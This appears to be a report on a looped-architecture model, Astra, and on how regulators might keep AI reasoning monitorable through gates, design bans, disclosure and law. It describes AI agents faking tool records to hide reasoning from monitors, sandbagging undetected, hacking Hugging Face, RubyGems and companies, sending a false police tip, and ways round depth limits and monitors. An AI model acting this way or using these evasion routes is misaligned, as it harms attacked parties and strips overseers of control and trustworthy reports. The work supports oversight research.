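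A few hours after the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he wanted to prevent a race into unmonitorable AI "kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but blamed causes other than architecture. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with careful technical specifications.

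Raschka thought the affair was overblown and called looping "just a tiny architectural tweak". He argued that adding layers also increases hidden computation, and nobody had treated larger models as a scandal. He accepted that a model that does more in each pass may write less. But GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, and he doubted that anyone considered Sol much less readable for that reason. He also noted that OpenAI has always hidden most of its models' reasoning from users, so any loss of readability would mainly affect the company's own staff.

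His comparison with larger models is less reassuring about future models. Doubling the layers of an ordinary model requires training a larger, more expensive one, but people running some looped models can just increase the number of loops.

### What "a factor of two" leaves open

Pachocki's statement rules out the worst interpretation of the report, since a model that took 1,000 latent steps would be hundreds of times as deep as GPT-4. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, and Pachocki compared Astra with a model from 2023 instead of its immediate predecessor. Redwood thinks OpenAI's later models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If GPT-4 had a depth of 10,000 and the model before Astra had 7,000, Astra could have a depth of 20,000, nearly three times its predecessor's, without contradicting his statement.

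Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Redwood's measure who now works at METR, pointed out that the statement would also be true if Astra's number of loops were adjustable and OpenAI had set it low. He wanted to know whether the company could raise the number with little or no further training, and whether the model would then perform much better. The 3.5-billion-parameter model shows that such an adjustment is possible, since it can make good use of 64 loops even though its developers very rarely used that many in training. In other looped models, performance becomes unpredictable when the number of loops exceeds what was used in training.

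It is also unclear how much difference a doubling makes. The forum post on Astra draws on research, in which its author took part, on how well models reason without writing. It reports that having 1.3 times as many layers was enough to double the length of task a model could complete this way. At that rate, twice as many layers would make the tasks about six times as long. The author isn't confident in the figure, which comes from open models that differed in other ways, and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones. Still, the figure gives some reason to think that a small increase in depth could greatly increase hidden ability.

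The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving doubts that limits on depth would help much unless they were very low. Specialists in the mathematics of circuits told him that a limit in the hundreds guarantees very little. He was apparently counting layers, which would put many existing models close to that range. The researcher Fabien Roger had proposed a far looser limit of 100,000 operations without readable text. By his count, GPT-3 used about 400 per token, so a model could loop through a network of that size 250 times before crossing the limit. By Redwood's formula, GPT-3 has a depth of about 8,000, and on that scale Roger's limit would be roughly 2 million.

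The key question is how much hidden reasoning a model needs to do harm, and the attack on Hugging Face lowered some people's estimates. OpenAI's agents had faked records of what their software tools did. A model that can do this needs only enough hidden reasoning to fake one record convincingly, not to plan a whole escape. It can then do the rest of its thinking in the faked record, where a monitor may not look. According to the post, twice GPT-4's depth is probably not enough to do this reliably, but 10 or 20 times might be.

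### Testing Astra without written reasoning

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, confirmed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without getting caught. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside text about something else, which suggests that it can mainly hide reasoning that it doesn't need to write down.

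Like AISI, other outside researchers tried to measure this hidden reasoning by requiring immediate answers. Simple arithmetic is no longer a useful test, because both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.5 got every question right in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. On competition mathematics, Astra scored 77% and GPT-5.5 39%. On ARC-AGI-2, puzzles in which the model has to infer a rule from a few examples, Astra scored 55% and GPT-5.5 1%. On sudoku, Astra scored only 31%, compared with 25% for GPT-5.5.

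The researchers had trouble turning these scores into a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of their 37 sets of tasks, and they had too few harder ones. Their short-answer tasks alone gave an estimate of 2.5 hours. When they added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed Astra would fail them all, the estimate fell to 19 minutes. When they instead removed the sets Astra had mastered, it fell to 9 minutes. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

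Even the human times in such tests can be guesses. For an earlier test of mathematics done without written reasoning, Redwood Research asked an AI model to estimate how long a typical competitor would need for each problem. The scores are therefore better evidence than the time estimates, and they show a large improvement on many kinds of task.

A sixfold gain from doubled depth would raise GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to about 18, close to one of the estimates for Astra. This may well be a coincidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how much deeper Astra is than GPT-5.5, and Astra also had better training. Another experiment in the same study suggests an explanation other than depth. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem, Astra's score rose by another 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no reasoning and hardly affect the longest chain, but they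 give the model more positions in which to work in parallel, so a limit on depth would not prevent gains of this kind.

Some people suspected that Astra had seen the mathematics problems in training, so Subramani wrote new questions that require a chain of facts. In one group, a model has to identify a city, find the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The city is always Belgrade, but each version describes it differently.

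| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital furthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As above, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each model answered every version 20 or 50 times, so the difference between 70% and 62% may be chance. But Astra's accuracy clearly falls as the chain gets longer. Subramani puts its limit at about four or five linked facts when some of them are obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. A person who knew the facts could answer within two minutes, yet Astra can fail these questions while solving mathematics problems that take people much longer, so an overseer can't assume that an ability measured on one kind of task applies to another.

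Subramani suspects that looping is especially useful for such questions. A model stores facts in particular layers. Suppose the fact about the airport is in layer 20, but the model doesn't work out the city until layer 50. In an ordinary model, layer 20 has already run by then, and the model may have to find the fact somewhere else or guess. In a looped model, layer 20 runs again with the city's name available. If this is right, two loops could add more hidden reasoning than the same number of new layers, and Raschka's comparison with a larger model would understate the change. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that had learned to use its layers better.

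### What OpenAI has not disclosed

It is still not certain that Astra uses looping. Kahn reports that OpenAI's researchers said they had limited it, but Pachocki's statement doesn't mention looping. Raschka notes that a model with more ordinary layers would fit the statement equally well, though he still considers looping highly likely. The forum post's author, who has no inside information, guesses that Astra runs three or four loops.

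The cause of the drop in monitorability is also uncertain. Pachocki attributed the trend to things other than architecture, but OpenAI's November study listed some architecture changes among the causes of better reasoning without text. Both statements could be true if looping contributed only a little to Astra's drop. If the number of loops in Astra can be changed, OpenAI could test this by measuring how well the model reasons without text at different settings.

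The answer would matter most for Astra's successors. If each extra loop adds little, companies will probably stop at a few, and looped models will remain close to ordinary ones. If performance keeps improving up to dozens of loops, a company under pressure from a rival could give up much of its model's readable reasoning by changing a single setting. A regulator would learn very little from knowing only that a model uses looping, because the term covers both Nanbeige's two loops and the research model's 64.

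## Ban, test or disclosure: the forms a restriction could take

A government or group of companies worried about opaque reasoning could forbid certain designs, test each finished model, or make companies publish what they build. It could also recommend readable designs, or open up all AI research and judge each new design as it appears. These options can lead to different decisions about the same model.

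Suppose the developer of the 120-layer model from the earlier table normally runs its layers twice for each token, which gives the model an opaque serial depth of 21,360. With a little extra training, the developer could run them eight times, for a depth of 85,440. The model writes a chain of thought at either setting, but with eight loops it writes less and solves harder problems. Looping also makes it 10% cheaper to train than an ordinary model that performs equally well.

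### Rules for designs and rules for results

Regulators in other industries have long had to choose between design standards and performance standards. A design standard prescribes how to build a product, while a performance standard sets a result and lets the manufacturer decide how to achieve it. To reduce pollution from cars, a government can require a particular filter in every exhaust, or it can limit the grams of pollution per kilometre. Scholars of regulation tend to favour performance standards when results are easy to measure, because companies can look for cheaper methods and the law doesn't tie them to old technology. A design standard has an advantage when results are hard to measure, because an inspector can still check for the filter.

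Volkswagen's emissions cheating shows how a performance standard can fail. In 2015 American regulators announced that the company had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

An architecture restriction is a design standard, while a monitorability gate is a performance standard, so it depends on measuring results. Results are harder to measure in AI than in cars, partly because a model might recognise a test and behave differently, even if its developer never intended this. But meeting a design standard doesn't guarantee the intended result. A model can write out its reasoning and still leave out what matters, just as a car can have the required filter and still pollute.

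### Hubinger's gate

In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (2026), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts in a personal capacity, proposed that companies agree to use a model internally only if testers doing their best can't get it to carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use any method of reading the model's internal states that the company uses in practice.

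For example, testers might ask a model to make a program run faster while secretly adding a way for outsiders to log in. The model fails the test if it does both and the monitor doesn't detect the added login. The test measures whether the model can do this, not whether it would do it on its own, so even a well-behaved model can fail.

Hubinger thinks the most important argument in AI companies' risk reports on their own models is that the models can't yet commit sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. The argument depends heavily on chains of thought, because models still struggle with such tasks unless they reason in writing, and still have limited control over what they write. In his view, opaque designs and training that puts pressure on the chain of thought are bad almost entirely because they could make sabotage easier to hide.

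People who defend these practices mostly predict that overseers can still monitor the models. Some expect interpretability to make internal reasoning readable, and others expect that training on the reasoning will make models explain themselves more fully. Hubinger replies that if they are right, they should be able to prove it by passing the test. Critics of chain-of-thought monitoring can accept this test because a company could pass it without any chain of thought, and supporters can accept it because a design that lets a model hide sabotage would fail.

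A company that fails the test could improve its monitoring until it catches the sabotage, or undo whatever made the model harder to monitor. The test would also apply to ordinary transformers, which get better at unwritten reasoning as they grow. As one commenter pointed out, companies would have to improve their monitoring to keep up.

Hubinger thinks the hardest part is deciding how much testers should help the model cheat. He thinks training it directly against the monitor would probably make the test too strict in the long run. He would rather testers apply as much pressure to evade monitors as the model realistically faces in its normal training. He would also start with something weaker than a full ban, such as a joint statement by the companies that nobody should use models that fail the test.

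Passing the gate does little good if the company doesn't then use the monitor. A participant in the online discussion of *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes an exchange with OpenAI's Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 position paper, about the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak said that OpenAI had wrongly assumed its sandboxes would keep models from doing harm during evaluations. It now monitors training runs and evaluations too. Because the attack happened during an evaluation, a rule that applies only from the start of internal use might not have prevented it. Testers have to run a model to find out whether it passes, so they need to supervise it during the test as well.

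### The case for deciding before training

One respondent to Hubinger tentatively preferred the gate to no commitment, but argued for a rule about architecture as well. By the time testers examine a model, many people have worked hard on it and the company has strong reasons to use it. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of sabotage attempts, and staff disagree about whether that is enough. Those who want to use the model can question the test, argue that real conditions are safer, or promise a better monitor. The respondent expects this fight to happen again with every model, and the decision to be biased towards using it.

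Undoing the change would be extremely expensive if it meant retraining the model. The writer predicts that companies would settle for something less, such as a little extra training to improve the score, and staff would then have to argue about whether this had really fixed the problem. Under an architecture restriction, the company would know it couldn't use the design before spending the money.

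The same reply objects that tests cover only misbehaviour somebody has already thought of. A company might test for hidden logins and stolen files but never think to test whether a model skews research results in favour of its own successor. Someone reading the chain of thought might notice this anyway. An opaque model could therefore match an ordinary one on every test while its overseers knew much less about it. Some people also think opaque reasoning makes a model more likely to scheme against its developers. Requiring models to pass a test wouldn't reduce that risk, because the test measures only whether a model can hide sabotage.

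The reply in defence of the gate was that critics with clear evidence that an opaque design damages monitoring can more easily get it removed from the next training run than critics who can only warn of possible harm.

But that evidence may come too late. A new architecture might make the first model no better at unwritten reasoning and only speed up improvement between generations. Suppose the first ordinary model can solve 10-minute problems without writing anything, and this limit doubles with each generation. With the new design, the limit also starts at 10 minutes but triples. The second generation reaches 30 minutes instead of 20, a difference testers could easily miss, since the best guess for Astra alone ranged from 15 to 40 minutes. The fourth generation reaches 270 minutes instead of 80, but by then the company may depend too heavily on the design to give it up. The reply therefore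 argues that the best time to restrict opaque designs is before companies invest much in them.

Astra's history gives each side some support. OpenAI could measure the drop in monitorability immediately, so evidence doesn't always take several model generations to appear. But it released the model anyway, even though *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that chain-of-thought monitoring is still its main bet for safety. However, nobody had set a condition that could block the release, and outsiders can't tell how much looping contributed to the drop.

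### Where to draw the line between designs

Supporters of an architecture restriction disagree about what it should forbid. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* compares a ban on every design that feeds internal numbers back through the model with a limit on the number of steps between pieces of readable text. The post moderately favors the ban, but says most technical experts probably prefer the limit. Those experts argue that a 128-layer model looped eight times is no harder to monitor than a 1,024-layer model that runs once.

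*What is neuralese?* compares looping to nuclear weapons. The smallest nuclear bombs are less powerful than the largest conventional ones, so a limit on explosive force would match the damage more closely than a ban on nuclear weapons does. But as the strategist Thomas Schelling argued, once countries accept small nuclear weapons, there is no natural place to stop. If companies accept two loops, they may find it equally hard to object to three or four. The paper reports that some safety researchers fear a series of steps that each seem reasonable but together remove every important safeguard, and it calls for regulation "with teeth" to prevent this.

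A ban can also include numerical limits. Sports forbid doping in principle, but many of the substances occur naturally in athletes' bodies, so tests use numerical thresholds. The cyclist Lance Armstrong boasted that he had never failed a test, but officials eventually punished him on his teammates' evidence. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* accepts that laws may need thresholds, but argues that people should still criticise companies that break the spirit of a norm. It also compares the existing norm for AI to a speed limit that doesn't give a speed, because nobody has yet set a number.

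A commenter on Hubinger's post suggested a narrower ban on designs whose hidden chain of reasoning can grow for as long as the model runs. The commenter saw perhaps a 25% chance that such designs become a problem, but thought they could quickly become much more dangerous than gradual changes in ordinary models. The designs also have a precise mathematical definition, which makes them easier to ban. The ban would forbid latent reasoning but allow most looped models.

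A broader ban might prohibit designs that people can inspect fairly well. In some looped models, researchers can convert the internal state after each loop into a word. One participant in the discussion of Astra's architecture tried this on a small version of ByteDance's Ouro and found that more than 95% of the words stayed the same from loop to loop. A monitor could concentrate on the few that changed, but this wouldn't explain why they changed, and many of the changes affected only phrasing. Another participant thought that a looped model might be easier to interpret than an ordinary model of the same depth, but that single words would still be much less useful to a monitor than a coherent chain of thought.

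A depth limit also has to account for loops that a developer adds after training, so it should apply to the maximum number of loops the model can run, even if the developer promises to use fewer.

### Redwood's three requests

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked companies to disclose more about their models but did not ask them to abandon any design.

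It first asks companies to report regularly how much opaque reasoning their designs may allow, and suggests opaque serial depth as the measure. Outside evaluators would verify the figure without needing to see the design. They could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. Companies should also disclose whether copies of a model can exchange internal states, because depth alone may not reveal this.

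The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that only staff use, because a company can abandon a design more cheaply at that stage. Companies could also report how much a new method improves a model's reasoning without text, compared with how much it improves overall ability. A large improvement in unwritten reasoning with little change in overall ability would be a warning, even if the depth stayed the same.

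Redwood Research also asks companies to share their evidence about monitorability and let outside experts check it. The experts would see the full results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out commercial secrets. They might do this every six months, and again whenever a new method made a leading model significantly deeper.

Finally, companies would publish a policy explaining which designs they consider risky, what evidence would show that such a design can be monitored, and how they weigh performance against monitorability. They would also reveal roughly how much of their research effort goes into these designs. People could then debate a design before a company finished building a model that used it.

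These reports would be more informative than a yes-or-no answer. Before Astra's release, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all told METR that they did not use architectures that allow neuralese, according to a METR employee writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence. But someone who takes neuralese to mean only latent reasoning could truthfully say the same about a model with two loops. A depth figure would show the change without anyone having to agree on what counts as neuralese.

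A company could disclose everything Redwood Research wants and still use the design. Disclosure restrains companies only if customers, rivals, staff or governments act on what they learn. But companies have less reason to manipulate a test they can't fail. The reply that argued for an architecture rule gave this as a reason to publish monitorability results without a pass mark. Companies could then also include tests that are too new or unreliable to decide whether a model may be used. For example, outsiders could give a model a hidden fault and check whether auditors find it.

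### The industry's stated preference

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, has published a brief on chain-of-thought monitorability. It advises developers to prefer designs that need written reasoning for long sequences of steps, "all else equal", until interpretability provides similar insight. It says that developers should treat any loss of monitorability as a significant disadvantage of latent reasoning, but that other considerations may override its recommendations.

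Companies usually consider opaque designs because they are cheaper or perform better, so all else is rarely equal. If looping saves our hypothetical developer 10% on a $10 billion training run, the company has to decide whether readable reasoning is worth $1 billion. The Frontier Model Forum gives no figure for what readable reasoning is worth. Its example is the easy case of a developer that rejects a slight increase in capability because it would make the reasoning much harder to read.

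The advice could still influence decisions when an opaque design's benefits are small, as they have been in some published experiments. Safety staff can also cite it when they argue with colleagues. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has ignored the advice or followed it and found a good enough reason to make an exception. Adding the policy that Redwood Research wants would help, because companies would have to explain in advance what they consider a good enough reason.

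### Bans under total research transparency

Plan A relies on much greater openness, which it calls total research transparency. Companies would publish nearly all their code, designs and experiments, but keep the trained models and some of the data secret. Anyone could buy computing time and run experiments on the latest models. If people objected to a design, the American and Chinese governments could examine it and agree to ban it, without having to define every kind of opaque reasoning in advance.

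The METR employee writes in Planned Obsolescence that Plan A would make rules easier to write and enforce, because many of the people best able to spot a violation work for rival companies and would see it as it happened. They could object even if a company broke only the spirit of a vague rule. A friend of the employee compared today's questionnaires to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door. Plan A would be more like giving the inspectors the building's blueprints.

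Openness would also reduce the temptation to work on opaque designs. Companies now have a reason to study them because a rival might be doing so secretly. Under total research transparency, they would know if a rival was making a serious attempt, and could immediately copy anything that worked. A company that developed an opaque design would make its own models harder to monitor without gaining a lasting advantage.

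Plan A also considers more restrictive arrangements. The last column gives Plan A's very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak out.

| Arrangement | Who can examine a new design | Share of progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and government auditors at secure sites, who release edited reports | 47% |
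| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who cannot leave or send information out | 14% |
| A halt to large-scale research | Nobody, because companies develop no new designs at scale | Not applicable |

Filtered transparency would do more to keep new methods out of the hands of secret projects, but it would restore the incentive to develop opaque designs. A company could hope to keep the advantage of such a design for itself, and would have a reason to persuade a small group of auditors that the design was safe. The authors prefer full openness because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects.

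Case-by-case bans would control the use of a design better than knowledge of it, because so much would leak. By the time governments banned an opaque architecture, a secret project might already have copied it. Public scrutiny could also discourage companies from doing safety research that might make them look bad. The Frontier Model Forum stops short of recommending that companies publish chains of thought for a similar reason: companies might feel pressure to make the reasoning look acceptable to the public. Plan A would let outsiders see much of this text, so it would need a strict rule against training models to make their reasoning look acceptable.

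Total research transparency would also require companies to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. The METR employee expects governments to settle for something more limited that relies on outside auditors.

### One looped model under five options

The table shows two architecture restrictions for a hypothetical model, a ban on all looping and a depth limit of 100,000. In this hypothetical, the monitor reliably catches sabotage when the model uses two loops but often misses it when the model uses eight.

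| Option | When someone decides | Two loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitorability gate | After training, before internal use | Allowed | Forbidden until monitoring improves |
| Ban on all looping | Before training | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Depth limit of 100,000 | Before training | Allowed | Allowed |
| Redwood's disclosure | No decision required | Allowed, with reports | Allowed, with new reports |
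| Industry preference | When the company chooses a design | Allowed if the company thinks the savings justify it | The same, but harder to justify |
| Total research transparency | Whenever governments take up an objection | Probably allowed, unless governments want to slow new algorithms | Probably forbidden if tests show the problem |

Only the ban on all looping would forbid the two-loop version outright, even though the monitor can handle it. The depth limit would allow the eight-loop version, which the monitor can't handle. A lower limit would forbid that version, but to set one, regulators would need to know how much depth is dangerous, and there is little evidence on that.

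The gate produces the most sensible results here, but only because the example assumes accurate tests. The developer would also have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the number of loops. Otherwise it could pass with two loops, switch to eight, and truthfully say it was using the same model. The depth reports have a similar gap. Redwood Research wants them to include the deepest model in significant use, which might not reveal that a company could quadruple the depth at any time. Redwood also asks more broadly for enough information to judge what a design makes possible, which should cover this.

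The results would differ for a 120-layer model that never loops but has been trained so well that it can hide sabotage without writing about it. The gate would stop this model, but both architecture restrictions would allow it. The industry's preference for certain designs would not count against it either, although the Frontier Model Forum separately advises developers to consider monitorability scores.

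The reply to Hubinger suggested combining his gate with an architecture rule. For example, companies might agree on a maximum depth of 30,000 and also require every finished model to pass the gate. The developer could then use two loops but not three, because a third would bring the depth to 32,040. It would know this before training, so staff wouldn't have to fight over a finished eight-loop model. The gate would still apply to models whose unwritten reasoning improved for reasons other than depth. But ordinary models are also getting deeper. The deepest open models that reason in text have a depth of about 17,000, and if that doubles every three to four years, it will pass 30,000 in about three years. The companies would then have to raise the limit or start restricting ordinary transformers.

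## Whether such a rule could be written into law and enforced

No major government bans AI designs for having reasoning that people can't read. The European Union comes closest, since under its code leading developers tell officials about new architectures and about reasoning that has become harder to read.

### What developers report in Europe

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to meet those duties. Bengio helped lead the drafting of its safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Following the code doesn't conclusively prove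 that a company has obeyed the law.

A signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, by the time it puts a model on the market. The full wording is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The report must include "a high-level description of the model's architecture" and explain how the model differs from the company's other models. The company must also describe anything that materially changes the risks. The code's examples include "novel architectures that materially improve the state of the art in computational efficiency" and information on whether safety measures still work, "e.g. if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans".

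The developer of the hypothetical 120-layer model would therefore probably have to report a switch from two loops to eight, because the model would write less and solve harder problems. But the code doesn't define "less legible" or ask for a figure such as opaque serial depth, and a company might think one sentence about looping was enough. Officials could check that sentence against the test samples in the report. Each report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. If the samples include the chain of thought, officials can read it themselves.

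Some of the deadlines suit looped models well. A company must update its report before it sells a model whose capabilities have changed materially, for instance because the model uses more computation to answer. The report also outlines the techniques the company plans to use over the next six months, so officials could learn of a new design before it is finished. However, the deadline for the first report depends on when the company puts a model on the market, so it could use an opaque model for its own research for months before a report was due.

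*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the code turns the voluntary reporting that Korbak, Pachocki and colleagues had requested into a filing with a named recipient. The public gains less from the change because EU confidentiality rules protect what companies send.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model or have it recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The code leaves the first decision to the company, which sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and may proceed only if the model meets them. To act against an opaque model, the Commission would have to show that the company's justification no longer held, perhaps because it relied on a monitor that had stopped working.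 Officials can therefore stop a particular model this way, but they can't prohibit a design in advance.

They would also need people who understand the reports. When the code came out, the experts who had led the drafting wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and worried that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

### Legal responsibility without a readable record

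*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that progress in capabilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. It starts from the year's incidents. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May, Anthropic's had sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini had hacked several companies.

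These cases don't fit easily into American criminal law. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* explains that the main federal hacking statute punishes intentional or knowing access without permission. Software can't be a defendant, and there is no evidence that the developers designed their models to break into other networks. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some legal experts therefore expect prosecutors to face an extremely high burden. A software company's lawyer told Tucker that responsibility would depend on what the developers knew, and compared them to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. Civil cases are easier to bring. In California, a company can't use its AI's autonomy as a defense, but it can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

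Written reasoning can strongly affect that last argument. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network. If the agent wrote a month earlier that it would look for a way out of its sandbox, and the company ignored this, the hospital has strong evidence that the company could have foreseen the attack. If the agent did the same thinking in internal numbers, the company can truthfully say that it saw no warning, so it would be in a better position in court for having made its model harder to read.

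*The Phantom Agent* by Gervais and Nay (2026) supports a good reply, which is that courts have never been able to observe intent directly, so they infer it from conduct or assign it by rule. They can hold a company responsible for its AI much as they hold an employer responsible for an employee. A law that made developers pay for the damage regardless of what they knew, as Aguirre proposes for the most dangerous systems, would compensate the hospital without anyone having to read the agent's reasoning.

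This reply is convincing about compensation, though McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that courts have not fully tested how existing law applies to AI. It is less convincing about prevention, because the hospital can be paid without anyone learning why the agent attacked. According to LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026), American state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence to keep. Requiring companies to keep their agents' chains of thought for a year or two would be an improvement and would cost them little, since a thousand words or so of reasoning take up a few kilobytes. A thousand latent steps in a model with a hidden size of 8,192 would take up about 16 megabytes, and investigators might not be able to read any of it.

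An earlier paper, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), argued more directly for designing AI agents to obey human laws, which would include refusing illegal orders. But laws impose duties on persons, so it is unclear how an AI could break one, as O'Keefe acknowledges in LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*. Inspectors could more easily check whether an agent was trying to obey the law if they could read its reasoning.

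### What American law would allow

The US government has already blocked AI models without a law written for that purpose. In 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos-class models, including the consumer version, Claude Fable 5. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that the order amounted to a complete ban because separating users by nationality was nearly impossible. He thinks such improvised measures leave companies unsure when the state will intervene. Officials could perhaps use the same power against opaque designs, but companies wouldn't know in advance which designs to avoid.

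By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. It could work like Hubinger's gate if the regulator chose to test monitorability, but only at release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of a new design during development. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled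 held throughout, AI would advance as much in that time as it would have in three years at the old pace.

The power to block a dangerous model is narrower than the power to ban a design. Under any of the three proposals, officials could probably stop an eight-loop model that hid sabotage during tests, but only after its developer had paid to train it.

The White House accord of September 2026 has even less to do with architecture. Reuters reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These commitments would affect model design only if the standards required auditors to examine it.

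### Finding out how a model is built

Inspectors would count chips under MIRI's draft, but a chip count doesn't reveal a model's design. The same 100,000 chips can train an ordinary transformer, a looped one or a model that thinks in latent steps. Inspectors would need to see the code or find indirect evidence to tell which design was being trained.

Inspectors who had the code could quickly calculate the model's depth using Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program. Confirming that the company runs the code it showed them would be harder. They could choose some of the model's recorded answers at random, run the declared code with the same inputs, and compare the results. If the company had declared two loops but used eight, the texts would be unlikely to match.

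Inspectors could also make a rougher check using power and timing. An ordinary transformer performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token. Running all its layers twice would take about 400 billion. An inspector who knew the model's size, the number of tokens it wrote and how hard its chips were working could notice the difference. But many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and chips rarely run at full speed, so a company could explain away a factor of two. A thousand latent steps before each answer would be much harder to disguise, unless the model also wrote a thousand tokens of meaningless text to account for the extra computation.

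Staff are probably the best source. Engineers need to know a model's architecture to train it, run it efficiently and fix it when it fails, so a company could hardly hide a looped design from them. In interviews like those Redwood suggests, a dishonest company would need many people to tell the same lie. Rewards could help too. America's Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who expose financial wrongdoing 10 to 30% of what it collects in large cases. At the same rates, a $500 million penalty would earn an engineer $50 million to $150 million.

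Europe already protects people who report breaches of many EU laws. But the experts who led the code's drafting thought these protections had gaps, and asked the AI Office to open its own channel for anonymous reports about AI. The channel would work better with a clear rule about design. An engineer can easily tell that a model loops eight times when the limit is two, but may be unsure whether its chain of thought has become "less legible".

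### Precise limits and ways around them

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer's post on an online forum, argues that regulators need exact thresholds. It says a ban on any AI that might cause human extinction would be useless because nobody could prove a violation until it was too late. The post cites nuclear agreements, which use figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Inspectors and export officials use these figures to decide what to watch. The figures are not themselves bans, but they show that a technical number can support international rules.

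The lawyer also warns that companies will design around whatever the law measures, as multinationals reduce their taxes without breaking the law. A limit on plutonium by weight is harder to evade this way, because a company can't redesign the material to weigh less. If a law prohibited feeding a model's internal state back into it without writing a token, a company could write a token at every step and send the internal numbers along with it, as the full-bandwidth transformer does. Redwood's definition covers that case, but the next design might use a channel that nobody has thought of.

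A law could combine a precise limit with a broader rule against designs that defeat its purpose. The EU code takes part of this approach, in that signatories are to interpret its commitments in light of their aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The drawback is that a company might spend billions on a design and then learn that officials considered it an evasion. Tax authorities deal with similar uncertainty by ruling on some arrangements before a taxpayer adopts them. An AI regulator could do the same for an architecture, provided it answered quickly and kept the design secret.

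Fines would have to be very large to deter companies from breaking the rule. If looping saves $1 billion on a training run and a violator has a one-in-four chance of being caught, only a fine above $4 billion would make breaking the rule unprofitable on average. The AI Act's maximum fine for these models is generally 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The power to take a model off the market is therefore a stronger deterrent. The lawyer notes that the AI Act's outright bans, on practices such as social scoring, cover selling and using a system but not building one. A design rule written that way would still let a company use an opaque model in its own research, where it could do the most to speed up a takeoff.

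### Developers the rule would miss

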